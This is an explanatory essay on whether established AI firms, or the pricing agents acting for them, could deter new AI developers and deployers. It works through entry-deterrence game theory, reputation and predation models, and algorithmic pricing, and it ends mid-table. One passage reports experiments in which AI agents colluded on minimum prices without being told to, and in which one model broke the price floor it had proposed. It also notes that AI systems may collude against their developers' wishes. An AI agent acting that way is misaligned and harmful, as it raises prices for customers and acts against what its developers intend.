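# Could coordinated AI incumbents lock out new AI developers and deployers?

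## What would it mean for AI incumbents to lock out newcomers?

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market, and an entrant is a firm that is coming into the market or deciding whether to. Incumbents usually earn more when entrants stay away. Economists use the term entry deterrence for anything an incumbent does to make entry look unprofitable. The practice is much older than AI. Airlines have fought new airlines on their routes, and manufacturers have locked in their biggest customers with contracts just before a patent expired.

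AI has revived the subject for two reasons. A fairly small group of companies builds the most capable AI systems, and much of the economy now buys from them. AI systems have also begun to set prices and watch rivals for firms, so software may respond to a newcomer within seconds. An incumbent can therefore be an established firm or an AI system that acts for it. The worry is that incumbents of either kind could respond to every new competitor so quickly and reliably that even newcomers with good products would not try to enter the market.

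Newcomers can enter the AI industry as developers or deployers. A developer trains AI models by gathering data and running large numbers of specialised chips to produce a model's numerical parameters, or weights. Frontier developers train some of the most capable models in existence. A deployer builds a product or service, such as a legal research tool, on a model. It often pays a developer for access to the model, usually through an application programming interface (API). The model then runs on the developer's servers, the deployer pays for what it uses, and the developer can limit or withdraw access.

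Some deployers avoid this dependence by using an open-weight model. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, defined open weights as trained weights that anyone can download and run, and contrasted them with Claude and GPT, which customers can reach only through an API. A deployer that runs a downloaded model on its own machines does not need the developer's permission to keep using it.

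To hurt a new developer, incumbents would have to undercut its prices or secure the chips, staff and customers it needs before it does. But a new deployer may buy its main input from an incumbent, which can raise the price or stop the supply.

A lock-out happens when newcomers who could compete on cost and quality stay out, or leave, because of what incumbents do or are expected to do. Suppose a start-up trains a coding model that costs twice as much to run as the leading one and solves fewer problems. If the start-up fails, it has lost to a better product. Now suppose its model matches the leading one on both counts. The start-up is locked out if investors refuse to fund it because they expect the leader to sell below cost for as long as the start-up survives, even if the leader never cuts its prices.

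### Barriers that come with the industry and barriers that incumbents build

Economists call an obstacle to newcomers a barrier to entry, but they have never agreed on what counts as one. The OECD's *Barriers to Entry* (2006) reports that some scholars count an obstacle only if the incumbents did not face it when they entered, while others count anything that hinders entry and reduces competition. The cost of training a large model is clearly a barrier under the second definition but not under the first, since OpenAI and Google had to pay it too. Most competition authorities ask whether entry is likely to happen soon enough, and on a large enough scale, to restore competition, rather than trying to settle the definition.

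The same proceedings divide barriers into structural and strategic ones, and that division matters more here. Structural barriers come from an industry's basic conditions, such as costs and demand. Incumbents create or strengthen strategic barriers on purpose, possibly to keep others out.

Newcomers to AI face structural barriers at every layer of the industry. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* puts Nvidia's share of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train most models, at 90 per cent in 2023. Three companies held 74 per cent of the cloud market that year. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and forecasters expected $660 billion for 2026. A newcomer that wants to train frontier models has to compete with that spending for chips and data-centre space, even if none of it was meant to keep newcomers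 out. The barriers have not closed the industry, since the number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

Strategic barriers depend on conduct. The risks in the brief include exclusive deals with owners of valuable data, selective access to the most capable models, and bundling AI with products customers already use. Such conduct can be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. For example, the 2006 proceedings note that advertising informs buyers but, in large amounts, can oblige every entrant to spend as much. Price cuts in AI can be just as hard to interpret. By the OECD's index, quality-adjusted language model prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Better technology and rivalry between developers could explain the whole fall, and customers gained from it. Predatory pricing, which means accepting lower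 profits for a time to drive out a rival, would have looked much the same at the time. The clearest difference comes later, if the incumbent recovers its losses by raising prices once the rival has gone.

Even a temporary lock-out can do harm. Many competition agencies become concerned about slow entry when the delay reaches two years, but in AI, according to the 2026 brief, a developer typically stays among those offering the best quality for the price for only a few months. A newcomer delayed by a year could arrive with a model that customers no longer want.

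A lack of new entrants does not prove that incumbents have locked them out. According to the 2006 proceedings, a long period without entry may mean that a market is already so competitive, or in such decline, that nobody wants to join it. Evidence of a lock-out has to come from what incumbents did and what would-be entrants expected.

### Three meanings of "coordinated"

A dominant firm could in principle lock out newcomers by itself. The AI industry has several strong incumbents, so lockout would depend largely on whether they act together. People use "coordinated" to mean at least three different things.

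In the simplest case, people at rival companies communicate and agree on a price, or on a customer whom none of them will supply. They may then use software to carry out the agreement. The OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), a background note for competition officials, mentions online poster sellers who used simple pricing algorithms to do this. Such agreements require human intent, and existing competition law covers them. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *OECD workshop addresses algorithms collusion issues* (2017) explains that an authority traditionally needs some proof of direct or indirect contact between the firms to establish an agreement.

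In other cases, firms use pricing software without agreeing to anything. Each firm installs a program that watches its rivals' prices and adjusts its own. If each program responds immediately to every price cut, no firm gains by cutting, and prices can stay high. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a cut. Competition law normally doesn't cover such conduct. The managers who install the software need not want or foresee the high prices.

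The best-known evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues, whose study the OECD note summarises, followed prices at some 16,000 stations from 2014 to 2019. Where two stations shared a local market and both adopted pricing software, margins rose by 28 per cent. Where a station had no local rival, prices did not change. This comparison matters because software that merely helped a station judge demand should have raised margins for the lone stations too. The programs may have learned to avoid competing or failed to learn how to compete, and prices would be similar either way.

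These two meanings are harder to separate when competitors use the same software supplier. If competing hotels or landlords all get their prices from one program, information can pass between them through the supplier even if they never speak to one another. The OECD note treats this as the biggest threat from pricing algorithms so far.

The third and newest meaning is cooperation that AI agents begin on their own initiative. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested three to eight agents in a simulated market. All of them bought at the same wholesale price, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. The agents that could message one another privately had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.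 When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list, which is parallel reaction again. This may be partly because agents built on the same model tend to behave alike, as Anthropic found in several other experiments.

Agents from different companies can cooperate too, though less dependably. The safety-testing company Andon Labs had models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot run competing vending machines for a simulated year, during which they could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began to coordinate prices, and that OpenAI's model proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. Both experiments concern prices among sellers already in the market, and cooperating to keep another seller out would be a further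 step.

No human has to intend cooperation of this third kind. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) says that AI systems can collude against their developers' wishes because they may learn that collusion is advantageous. A legal paper, *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), argues that it may be impossible to ascribe intent to an AI agent in the traditional sense. Regulators can still hold a business responsible. The law firm Bristows reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said in March 2026 that a business is responsible for its AI agent's conduct as it is for an employee's, even when another company supplied the agent.

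### The entry game

A threat deters only those who believe it, whoever makes it. Economists study this with a small game between one incumbent and one entrant. The entrant moves first and either stays out or enters. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either accommodates, sharing the market at profitable prices, or fights, for instance by selling below cost. The payoffs below are profits per period, in any unit of money.

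| What happens | Incumbent earns | Entrant earns |
|---|---|---|
| The entrant stays out | 10 | 0 |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates | 4 | 4 |
| The entrant enters and the incumbent fights | −2 | −2 |

The incumbent would like to announce that it will fight anyone who enters. An entrant that believed this would expect to lose 2 by entering and get 0 by staying out, so it would stay out. The incumbent would then keep its 10 without fighting.

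We can work backwards from the last decision to see whether the entrant should believe the threat to fight. Once the entrant has come in, the incumbent can no longer earn 10. It would earn 4 by accommodating and lose 2 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant can predict this, so it enters to earn 4 rather than staying out and earning 0. Each firm then earns 4.

The threat is empty because, once a newcomer has entered, carrying it out would lower the incumbent's payoff by 6 and achieve nothing. A threat is credible only if carrying it out would still be in the threatener's interest when the time came. The plans "stay out" and "fight if anyone enters" do form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side gains by changing its own plan alone, but only because the incumbent never has to act on its plan. Working backwards eliminates this equilibrium and leaves entry followed by accommodation,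 which game theorists call the subgame perfect equilibrium.

A real entrant may be unsure whether the incumbent will fight. If it puts the probability of a fight at *p*, then with the same numbers it expects to earn 4(1 − *p*) − 2*p*, or 4 − 6*p*, from entering, which is positive as long as *p* is below two-thirds. An entrant that sees an even chance of a fight still expects a profit of 1, so a threat it only half believes will not keep it out.

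The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. The threat would be believable if fighting paid the incumbent more than accommodating. That could be true of a developer whose costs are far below the entrant's, but an entrant that loses to a rival's lower costs has not been locked out. The incumbent could also make the threat believable by arranging beforehand to be penalised if it accommodates, which economists call a commitment. Here a contract that cost it more than 6 if it failed to fight would be enough. The game also ends after one entrant and one period, whereas a real incumbent may fight the first entrant to deter the next.

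### Who the incumbents are, and what they would need

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead frontier AI, in an order that depends on the test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra top the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the late-November ranking by user votes in IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), with Meta's Muse Wonder fourth. Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu follow, several of them with open-weight models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's open-weight Ergo as 177 days behind.

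Four conditions must all hold for these companies, or agents acting for them, to lock out a newcomer. First, the incumbents have to notice the entrant. Software makes this easier where prices are public, and in 2017 the OECD described a concern that algorithms would let firms detect price cuts and retaliate very quickly. A new developer is harder to notice because it can train a model in private for months, but a deployer that buys API access from an incumbent sends its requests through that incumbent's servers.

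The second condition is that the incumbents can hurt the entrant. This is an assumption of the entry game, in which the entrant loses 2 in a fight. In practice, how much they can hurt it depends on what the entrant needs and where else it can get it. A deployer that can switch to an open-weight model 93 days behind the frontier is much harder to hurt than one with a single supplier, unless its customers insist on the very best model.

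Thirdly, the incumbents must want to hurt the entrant when the time comes. The threat in the game fails this condition, but a threat that costs less to carry out is much more likely to meet it. A price war costs an incumbent money on every customer it serves, including existing ones. Refusing to supply one small deployer costs only that deployer's business, so the incumbent may be quite willing to do it.

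The last condition is that the incumbents can keep fighting. In the game a fight costs each side 2 per period, and in a longer contest the side with less money gives way first, which favours a large company over a start-up but not necessarily over an entrant with a rich parent company. Several incumbents fighting together would find this harder, because each does better if the others bear the losses. If the entrant gives up, the high profits the incumbents have protected will attract another.

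## When is a threat to punish an entrant believable?

In the 1970s, the German economist Reinhard Selten found that, under strict game theory, an incumbent that expects several entrants has no better reason to fight than the incumbent in the entry game. This holds even though the other entrants can watch what happens to the first, which seems to give the incumbent a reason to fight to deter them.

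### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten 1974, published as a journal article in 1978) describes a chain with branches in 20 towns. In each town, one local firm may open a competing shop. The local firms decide one after another, and each sees what happened to those before it. Selten used different payoffs, but those of the entry game (10 for the chain if it is alone in a town, 4 if it shares and −2 if it fights) give the same result.

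In the 20th and last town, the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it accommodates, and the 20th firm enters whatever happened in the earlier towns. In the 19th town, a fight would cost the chain 6 and could not change what the 20th firm does, so the chain accommodates there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town, so all 20 firms enter and the chain earns 80.

Now suppose the chain plans to fight entrants in the first 17 towns and accommodate them only in the last three. If the first 17 firms believe this and stay out, the chain earns 182. If eight of them enter anyway and the chain fights them all, it still earns 86. Selten expected well-informed people to follow this deterrence strategy, and he called the "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and the theory the "chain store paradox". He attributed it to the limits of human reasoning. In his account, people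 can decide by routine, by imagining how events might unfold, or by strict logic, and even someone who has followed the logic may not act on it.

The unravelling assumes that there is a last entrant and that everyone knows which one it is. It also assumes that everyone knows the incumbent's payoffs, that the incumbent cannot change them beforehand, and that an entrant can always survive a period of losses. Later economists dropped these assumptions one at a time, and each time found circumstances in which an incumbent would fight.

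### Building capacity before anyone enters

An incumbent may be able to change its own payoffs before the entrant decides whether to enter. *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (Dixit, 1980) studies an incumbent that invests in production capacity in advance. Because the money for the machines is spent whether or not the incumbent uses them, flooding the market in a price war costs it less than if it still had to buy them.

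Suppose the incumbent buys enough machines to fight a price war. If it fights, it uses all of them and earns −2, as before. If it has the market to itself, a few machines stand idle, which costs it 2, so it earns 8 instead of 10. If it shares the market, it sells far less and the idle machines cost it 7, so it earns −3 instead of 4. Once a rival enters, the incumbent now loses 1 less by fighting than by sharing. The entrant can work this out and stays away, so the incumbent earns 8, twice what it would have earned by sharing the market without the extra machines.

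The threat has become believable because the incumbent has made accommodating the entrant less profitable for itself. This works only if the incumbent cannot undo it. If it could sell the idle machines for more than 1, it would do better to sell them and accommodate. An AI developer that bought chips to fight a price war would have the same problem if other firms would rent the spare ones at a good price.

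The incumbent must also want to use the capacity once the entrant has arrived. The economist Michael Spence argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to deter entry. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit showed that Spence's result depended on a threat that the incumbent would not carry out.

Even a large investment may fail to deter entrants if the incumbent could do better by closing down. Most models assume that incumbents never close. *The Effect of Exit on Entry Deterrence*, a US Federal Trade Commission working paper, drops that assumption for incumbents that could avoid fixed costs by leaving. In its model, some strategies that otherwise keep entrants out stop working entirely, while others work better.

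### A small doubt about the incumbent

In Selten's game, entrants know exactly what the incumbent gains and loses. Real entrants seldom know this, because the incumbent may have lower costs than they think, or managers who enjoy a fight. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) therefore makes the entrants slightly uncertain about the incumbent. With a small probability *p*, the incumbent is "strong", meaning that it gains from fighting and always fights. Otherwise it is "weak" and loses by fighting, as in Selten's game, but it can imitate a strong one. If it accommodates even one entrant, it reveals that it is weak, and all later entrants come in.

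In the entry game, a weak incumbent accommodates the last entrant, so that entrant stays out only if *p* is above two-thirds, the cut-off found earlier.

With two entrants left, a weak incumbent may fight the first as a bluff. If *p* is below two-thirds, it cannot bluff every time, because a fight would then leave the last entrant's estimate of *p* unchanged and that entrant would come in. In equilibrium, the weak incumbent bluffs just often enough that a fight raises this estimate to two-thirds, which keeps the last entrant out. By Bayes' rule, the estimate after a fight equals *p* divided by the total chance of a fight, so that chance must be *p* divided by two-thirds. The first of the two entrants stays out if the chance of a fight is above two-thirds, which happens when *p* is above 4/9.

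The same steps give a cut-off of 8/27 with three entrants left, and (2/3)ⁿ with *n* left. If entrants think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the incumbent is strong, they all stay out as long as at least 18 of them are left. In Kreps and Wilson's example, where an entrant loses as much from a fight as it gains from entering unopposed, this takes little more than ten. A weak incumbent with that many entrants left would fight every time, because a reputation for toughness is worth more to it than what it would lose in one fight.

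The result is fairly robust. It holds whether the incumbent faces many entrants or one that gets many chances to enter. Paul Milgrom pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that entrants need not even doubt the incumbent's payoffs, as long as each is unsure whether the *other* entrants know the incumbent is weak. The number of occasions the incumbent has left to show toughness does matter. When Kreps and Wilson let the two sides meet more often for smaller stakes, the entrant stayed out until almost the end.

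Kreps and Wilson also consider an incumbent that does not know whether the entrant would profit from entering even if it had to fight. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and the result is a price war that works like a game of chicken. In each round, a weak firm gives in with a small probability and otherwise keeps fighting, and both firms lose money until one yields. An incumbent that could frighten off a start-up may therefore face a long fight with an entrant that has a reputation of its own.

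*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that any incumbent enjoys fighting. In its model, a fight always costs the incumbent money in the market where it takes place. Entrants assign a small probability to the incumbent following a fixed habit, such as fighting everyone. As that probability approaches zero, fights become vanishingly rare, but the chance that a fight would deter the next entrant does not approach zero. A record with few price wars is therefore consistent with successful deterrence as well as with no deterrence at all.

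A reputation for fighting entrants deters others only if they know about the earlier fights. An incumbent that quietly gives discounts to an entrant's three largest customers may ruin that entrant, but it gains little reputation with others who never hear about it. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, reputation also fails to deter some entrants, who face such a lucrative market that they enter even when a fight is certain.

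### Entrants that depend on investors

So far, the entrant has left because staying was unprofitable. It may also have to leave because it has run out of money. According to the old "long purse" argument, a rich incumbent could outlast a poor rival. But if the rival is a good business, its investors would presumably lend it enough to survive, and an incumbent that expected this would have no reason to attack.

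*A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) explains that investors hold back funding because they worry that managers will waste or divert the money. Investors can reduce this problem by committing to stop funding the firm if it performs badly, but that commitment gives rivals a reason to make it perform badly.

Suppose the market lasts three periods, the entrant's investors withdraw after one period of losses, and no other entrant is waiting. An incumbent that accommodates throughout earns 4 in each period, or 12 in all. One that fights in the first period earns −2 + 10 + 10 = 18. The threat is believable even though everyone knows when the market will end, because a fight changes what happens next, which it did not do in Selten's game.

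Investors could protect the entrant by promising to keep funding it through bad periods, but the entrant's managers would then have less reason to perform well. The best contract is therefore a compromise that leaves the entrant partly exposed to punishment. The argument applies most strongly to a start-up that must raise money every year or so.

### A market with no last period

Selten's argument starts from the last town, so it doesn't apply if nobody knows which period will be the last. Economists then add up profits over an endless future, giving later ones less weight. The discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, is the value today of 1 earned next period. It falls when interest rates rise or when the market becomes less likely to survive.

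Suppose an entrant has just come in. If the incumbent accommodates for ever, its profits are worth

4 + 4*d* + 4*d*² + … = 4/(1 − *d*).

If it fights once, the entrant leaves and nobody else ever tries, its profits are worth

−2 + 10*d* + 10*d*² + … = −2 + 10*d*/(1 − *d*).

The fight costs the incumbent 6 now, the difference between 4 and −2. In each later period it brings 6 more, the difference between 10 and 4, and those gains are worth 6*d*/(1 − *d*) today. Fighting is at least as good when

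6*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 6.

Dividing by 6 and multiplying by 1 − *d* gives *d* ≥ 1 − *d*, so *d* must be at least one half. Kreps and Wilson's model gives the same cut-off with these payoffs, since a weak incumbent with *d* below one half accommodates the first entrant.

The requirement that *d* be at least one half is easy to meet. A firm that could earn 10 per cent a year elsewhere has a yearly *d* of about 0.91, which makes the future gains worth ten times the cost of the fight. The condition becomes stricter if the entrant holds out, because the incumbent pays 6 in each period of fighting and collects only afterwards. A fight of *m* periods is then worthwhile if *dᵐ* is at least one half. At *d* = 0.9, fighting for six periods is worthwhile but fighting for seven is not.

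Fast technical change also makes the condition harder to meet. If there is an even chance each year that a new technology will wipe out the market, *d* is below one half even for a very patient firm, and fighting is unprofitable. This is a real possibility in AI, given the OECD's finding that developers stay competitive only briefly. Monopoly profits three years away are worth little to a developer that may no longer have a leading model by then.

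The calculation shows only that an incumbent may be willing to fight, because it assumes that the entrant leaves and that others stay away. Whether they do depends on what they expect. If they expect the incumbent to fight every entrant until the first time it accommodates one, fighting protects its position, so it fights. If they expect it to accommodate whatever it did before, fighting achieves nothing, so it accommodates. Both sets of expectations are consistent with everyone acting in their own interest. Milgrom and Roberts found the same in a model with an endless series of entrants, where an equilibrium with a believable threat was easy to find but there were many other equilibria.

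### The Chicago objections

Scholars of the Chicago school, a tradition in economics and law that is sceptical of much antitrust enforcement, doubted that sensible firms ever engage in predatory pricing. Robert Bork called it "a phenomenon that probably does not exist" in 1978. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in *Matsushita* (1986). In *Brooke Group* (1993), it required anyone alleging predatory pricing to prove that the accused firm had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses.

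Milgrom and Roberts trace the case for doubting such threats to the economist John McGee. Cutting prices to drive out a rival is expensive for the predator. A rival that understands the low prices are temporary can wait for them to end. If the rival leaves, higher prices will attract another, so the monopoly profits will not last. The legal scholar Christopher Leslie argues that pricing algorithms defeat these objections, but each objection can be examined without considering algorithms.

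A fight can cost the incumbent far more than the entrant. Suppose the incumbent sells nine units for every one the entrant sells, and both sell at 2 below cost. The incumbent loses 18 and the entrant loses 2. Replacing −2 with −18 in the calculation above, a fight costs the incumbent 22 compared with accommodating. With the same gain of 6 in each later period, *d* must be at least 0.79 for the fight to be profitable. The objection means that fighting is profitable in fewer cases, but a patient incumbent could still want to fight.

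Whether a rival waits depends on its finances and on how long it expects the low prices to last. A rival with investors like those in Bolton and Scharfstein's model may be unable to wait. The last objection, that new rivals will keep coming, is harder to answer because the simple calculation assumed that no rival would ever come back.

### When rivals keep coming

*A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2025) addresses this question with a model in which an incumbent faces possible entrants forever. All firms know each other's payoffs and none runs short of money, so neither reputation nor an ability to outlast entrants financially can explain the results.

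In the model, whenever the incumbent is alone, a potential rival appears with probability *q* each period and decides whether to pay a one-off cost *k* to enter. A period is the time the incumbent needs to react, so a rival that enters earns the normal competitive profit for one period. The incumbent then fights or accommodates, and the rival stays or leaves. Reaction times in older industries could be long. When the chip designer Icera entered Qualcomm's market in October 2008, Qualcomm did not respond before July 2009.

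Rey and colleagues compare what the incumbent gives up in a period of fighting with what it gains from a period alone in the market. The ratio of the two, *r*, is (4 + 2)/(10 − 4) = 1 with the payoffs used here. If the incumbent expects to be alone for good after a fight, fighting is profitable when *r* is at most *d*/(1 − *d*), which is the general form of the calculation above. If new rivals will keep coming in, the gain lasts only until the next one arrives, so (1 − *q*)*d* replaces *d* and *r* must be at most (1 − *q*)*d*/(1 − (1 − *q*)*d*).

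Three outcomes are possible. The table gives the conditions for each, using the payoffs of the entry game. In that game, a rival earns 4 per period in peace and loses 2 in a fight, before the entry cost.

| Outcome | What happens | When it can occur |
|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | The first rival enters and stays for good | For any *d* and *q* |
| Recurrent predation | Each new rival enters for one period, meets a fight and leaves | *k* is at most 4 and (1 − *q*)*d* is at least one half |
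| Monopolisation | Rivals stay out because they expect a fight | *k* is at least 4 and *d* is at least one half |

The entry cost matters so much because it determines whether a rival can cover its costs in a single period. A rival that can will enter even if it knows that the incumbent will fight, so the incumbent has to fight repeatedly. With *d* at 0.9, this is worthwhile as long as *q*, which measures how often rivals appear, is no higher than 4/9. If rivals appear more often than that, the incumbent accommodates them, as the Chicago school predicted.

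If one period's profit does not cover the entry cost, the condition does not depend on *q*. Even if a potential rival appears in every period, each one expects a fight, sees that it would not recover *k*, and stays away, so the incumbent never has to pay for a price war. High prices therefore don't attract new firms in this case, contrary to Bork's assumption. His objection is fully right only if a new rival is certain to appear in every period and entry costs nothing, in which case accommodation is the only equilibrium.

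For AI, this suggests that incumbents can deter new developers more easily than new deployers. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to recover the cost before incumbents can react. A deployer that rents a model through an API can enter cheaply, earn something and leave, so driving out one such firm may do little to discourage the next. Rey and colleagues argue that, for large technology companies, network effects and data tend to raise the profits from predation, which lowers *r*, and also make entry more expensive, and that both changes favour monopolisation.

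The table also shows how much the outcome depends on expectations. With these payoffs, accommodation is always possible, even where predation is too. A rival that expects peace from the next period onwards will put up with one period of fighting. It loses 2 now and gains 4*d*/(1 − *d*) later, so staying is profitable whenever *d* is at least one third. Fighting then fails to drive the rival out, so the incumbent has no reason to start. A rival that expects further fighting leaves at once, which makes the fight worthwhile for the incumbent. Rey and colleagues prove that the incumbent always earns more in the predatory outcomes, but that does not let it choose them. In Kreps and Wilson's earlier reputation model, a small doubt about the incumbent is enough to single out the outcome in which entrants stay away.

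These results make predation hard to identify from prices. *Predatory Pricing*, a study of the theory and the law, proposes a test that includes probable recoupment and a price below cost. Rey and colleagues agree that recoupment matters but find that pricing below cost is neither necessary nor sufficient. An incumbent can keep out rivals that face high entry costs while pricing above its own average cost, and a price below cost may fail to drive out a rival that expects good profits later.

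Not every form of predation harms customers. Under recurrent predation, they get low prices each time the incumbent fights, and if rivals enter often enough and prices fall far enough, customers may do better than they would under peaceful sharing. They get no such benefit from monopolisation, because the incumbent never has to cut its prices. A ban on predation would help customers in that case, but a court would have difficulty finding a price war to punish.

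Some economists have instead proposed limiting how the incumbent may respond. Aaron Edlin's rule would freeze a monopolist's prices for 12 to 18 months if an entrant undercut it by 20 per cent. Rey and colleagues show how such a freeze can allow entry that threats would otherwise deter. Suppose entry costs 7 and *d* is 0.9. A rival that expects a fight after one period earns only 4 before it has to leave, so it stays out. If the incumbent may not react for one more period, the rival earns 4 + 3.6 = 7.6 and enters. When the freeze ends, the incumbent will accommodate the rival if new rivals are common enough (*q* above 4/9) and will fight if they are less common.

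## Do speed and automation make the threat more believable?

Software can respond to a newcomer within minutes and follow a rule that its owner wrote before the newcomer arrived, which a human price manager can seldom do. The quick response shortens the time in which an entrant can earn anything. The fixed rule might make the threat in the entry game more believable, even though the incumbent would rather share the market once the entrant has come in. Firms often buy both capabilities in one program, but if the owner overrides the program whenever it loses money, it responds quickly without committing the incumbent to the rule.

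### The time before an incumbent responds

In the early 1980s the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that a market with only one or two sellers can serve customers well if outsiders can enter and leave freely. Their theory depends on incumbents being slow. Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, called a market contestable if entry is absolutely free and exit absolutely costless. By free entry he meant that a newcomer can produce as cheaply and as well as the incumbent, and by costless exit that the newcomer can resell whatever it bought, less ordinary wear.

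In such a market, a newcomer can undercut an overpriced incumbent, collect a profit "before prices change" and leave. Baumol called this hit-and-run entry. The threat of such entry alone keeps even a monopolist from earning more than a normal return. Baumol presented contestability as a benchmark and said real markets rarely, if ever, meet it.

In the theory, entrants judge their prospects by the prices incumbents charge before entry, which makes sense only if those prices last for a while afterwards. Suppose that entry has a sunk cost of 6. The entrant slightly undercuts the incumbent and earns 3 a month until the incumbent matches its price. Customers then return to the supplier they know, and the entrant earns nothing.

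| Time until the incumbent matches | Entrant earns before then | Result if it loses all 6 on leaving | Result if it can resell its assets for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 9 | +3 | +8 |
| One month | 3 | −3 | +2 |
| One day | 0.1 | −5.9 | −0.9 |

An incumbent deters entry if it can match a new rival's price in less than two months. A one-day delay is short enough to do this, but a three-month delay invites entry. An incumbent that responds fast enough may keep its high price indefinitely, because no rival enters and forces it to cut.

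The incumbent in this example never sells below cost. Its threat to match the newcomer's price would be believable even without speed, because matching wins back customers at a price that is still profitable. If the newcomer cuts its price again, the incumbent can keep matching until the price reaches cost. Speed turns this ordinary competitive response into an obstacle because the incumbent matches the price before the newcomer has recovered its costs.

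The last column of the table shows that the newcomer needs fewer days if it can recover more when it leaves. If it can resell its assets for 5, it needs only ten days. If it could recover everything, even one day would be profitable, as in Baumol's theory.

The example also assumes that customers go back as soon as the prices are equal. If the newcomer kept enough of them to earn 1 a month, it would recover the 6 it spent in about six months, however quickly the incumbent matched its price. A newcomer can also sign up customers before it opens. If their contracts guarantee it 3 a month for more than two months, it makes a profit even if the incumbent matches its price on the first day.

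Speed has a similar effect in the model where new rivals keep appearing, because each period in that model lasts as long as the incumbent takes to react. Suppose entry costs 2 and a rival earns 4 before the incumbent fights. Each rival then enters, makes a profit of 2 and leaves, and customers get low prices during each fight. If software cuts the reaction time to a tenth, a rival earns only 0.4 before the fight and would lose 1.6 by entering. Rivals that expect a fight then stay out, and customers no longer get the low prices.

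For AI companies, what matters is how long an incumbent takes to match a newcomer's quality as well as its price. An incumbent developer can change its API price in a day, but it may need months to train a model that matches a newcomer's better one. Fast pricing software therefore protects incumbents best against newcomers whose only advantage is a lower price. Deployers with low entry costs would have little to fear even from fast price cuts, since a few days of sales can cover those costs.

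### Deterrence at prices above cost

A case from the airline industry closely resembles the worked example. *Stopping Above-Cost Predatory Pricing* (Edlin, 2001) reports that when Vanguard Airlines began cheap flights between Kansas City and Dallas, American Airlines cut its fares by more than 25 per cent to match and added many flights. After Vanguard gave up, American raised its fares and reduced its flights. The US government sued, and the trial court ruled for American because its fares had stayed above its variable cost, the cost that rises with each extra flight.

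Edlin calls this above-cost predation. It works for an incumbent with an advantage over newcomers, such as lower costs, a familiar brand or a frequent-flyer scheme, because the incumbent can make a profit at a price that causes newcomers to lose money. The incumbent then has no losses to recoup. Courts that ask whether a firm sold below cost and could later recover its losses therefore look for the harm in the wrong period. In Edlin's account, the harm comes before entry, when customers pay high prices because potential rivals are afraid to enter.

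As an appeals court judge, Stephen Breyer defended the courts' approach by saying that low prices today are a sure benefit to customers. Edlin answers that if newcomers stay away because they expect incumbents to cut prices in response, customers never get the low prices.

Edlin's proposed price freeze changes the incumbent's incentives before anyone enters. An incumbent that may not respond to entry with a price cut can't charge a high price and rely on matching later, so it has to keep its price low all the time if it wants to discourage entry. Edlin accepts that the freeze would sometimes protect newcomers with higher costs than the incumbent. Customers would still gain, but the economy as a whole might not.

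Other scholars disagreed. Elhauge (2003) argued against barring above-cost price cuts. Another article called *Predatory Pricing*, in the *Antitrust Chronicle* (2022), argues for keeping the below-cost test but dropping the need to prove recoupment, on the ground that a cost-based test creates less uncertainty and so deters fewer welcome price cuts. That reform would not affect the incumbent in the worked example, which never sells below cost. As incumbents get faster, more of their power to deter entrants comes from conduct that a below-cost test allows.

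### A rule fixed in advance

Most pricing programs are simple. A typical instruction, according to Chen (2026) in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, is to match a named competitor's lowest price unless it drops below a minimum. She argues that regulators should look at the structure of such systems instead of treating them as people who might conspire. One structural feature she identifies is commitment, since a program keeps applying the same rule until somebody changes it.

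Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, analyze the value of commitment, both alone and combined with speed. In their model, two firms sell similar products. One sets its price by hand at the start of each period and considers only that period's profit. The other uses an algorithm, which consists of an opening price and a rule for changing that price after observing the rival's.

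In the model, speed is a number α between 0 and 1, the share of each period that remains after the algorithm has responded. If the algorithm can change its price every 15 minutes and the rival every hour, α is three-quarters. Commitment is the product of two numbers. The first, β, is how much the algorithmic firm values next period's profit compared with this period's. The second, γ, is the chance that the firm is still bound by its existing program at the start of a period. For a firm that sets prices daily and rewrites its program about once a month, γ is roughly 0.97.

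In the paper's numerical example, production costs nothing and each firm's sales are 1 − 0.75 × its own price + 0.5 × its rival's price. The table shows the outcome for the extreme values of speed and commitment, and what the two firms would do as a cartel.

| What the algorithm provides | Algorithmic firm's price | Rival's price | Algorithmic firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
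| Neither speed nor commitment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
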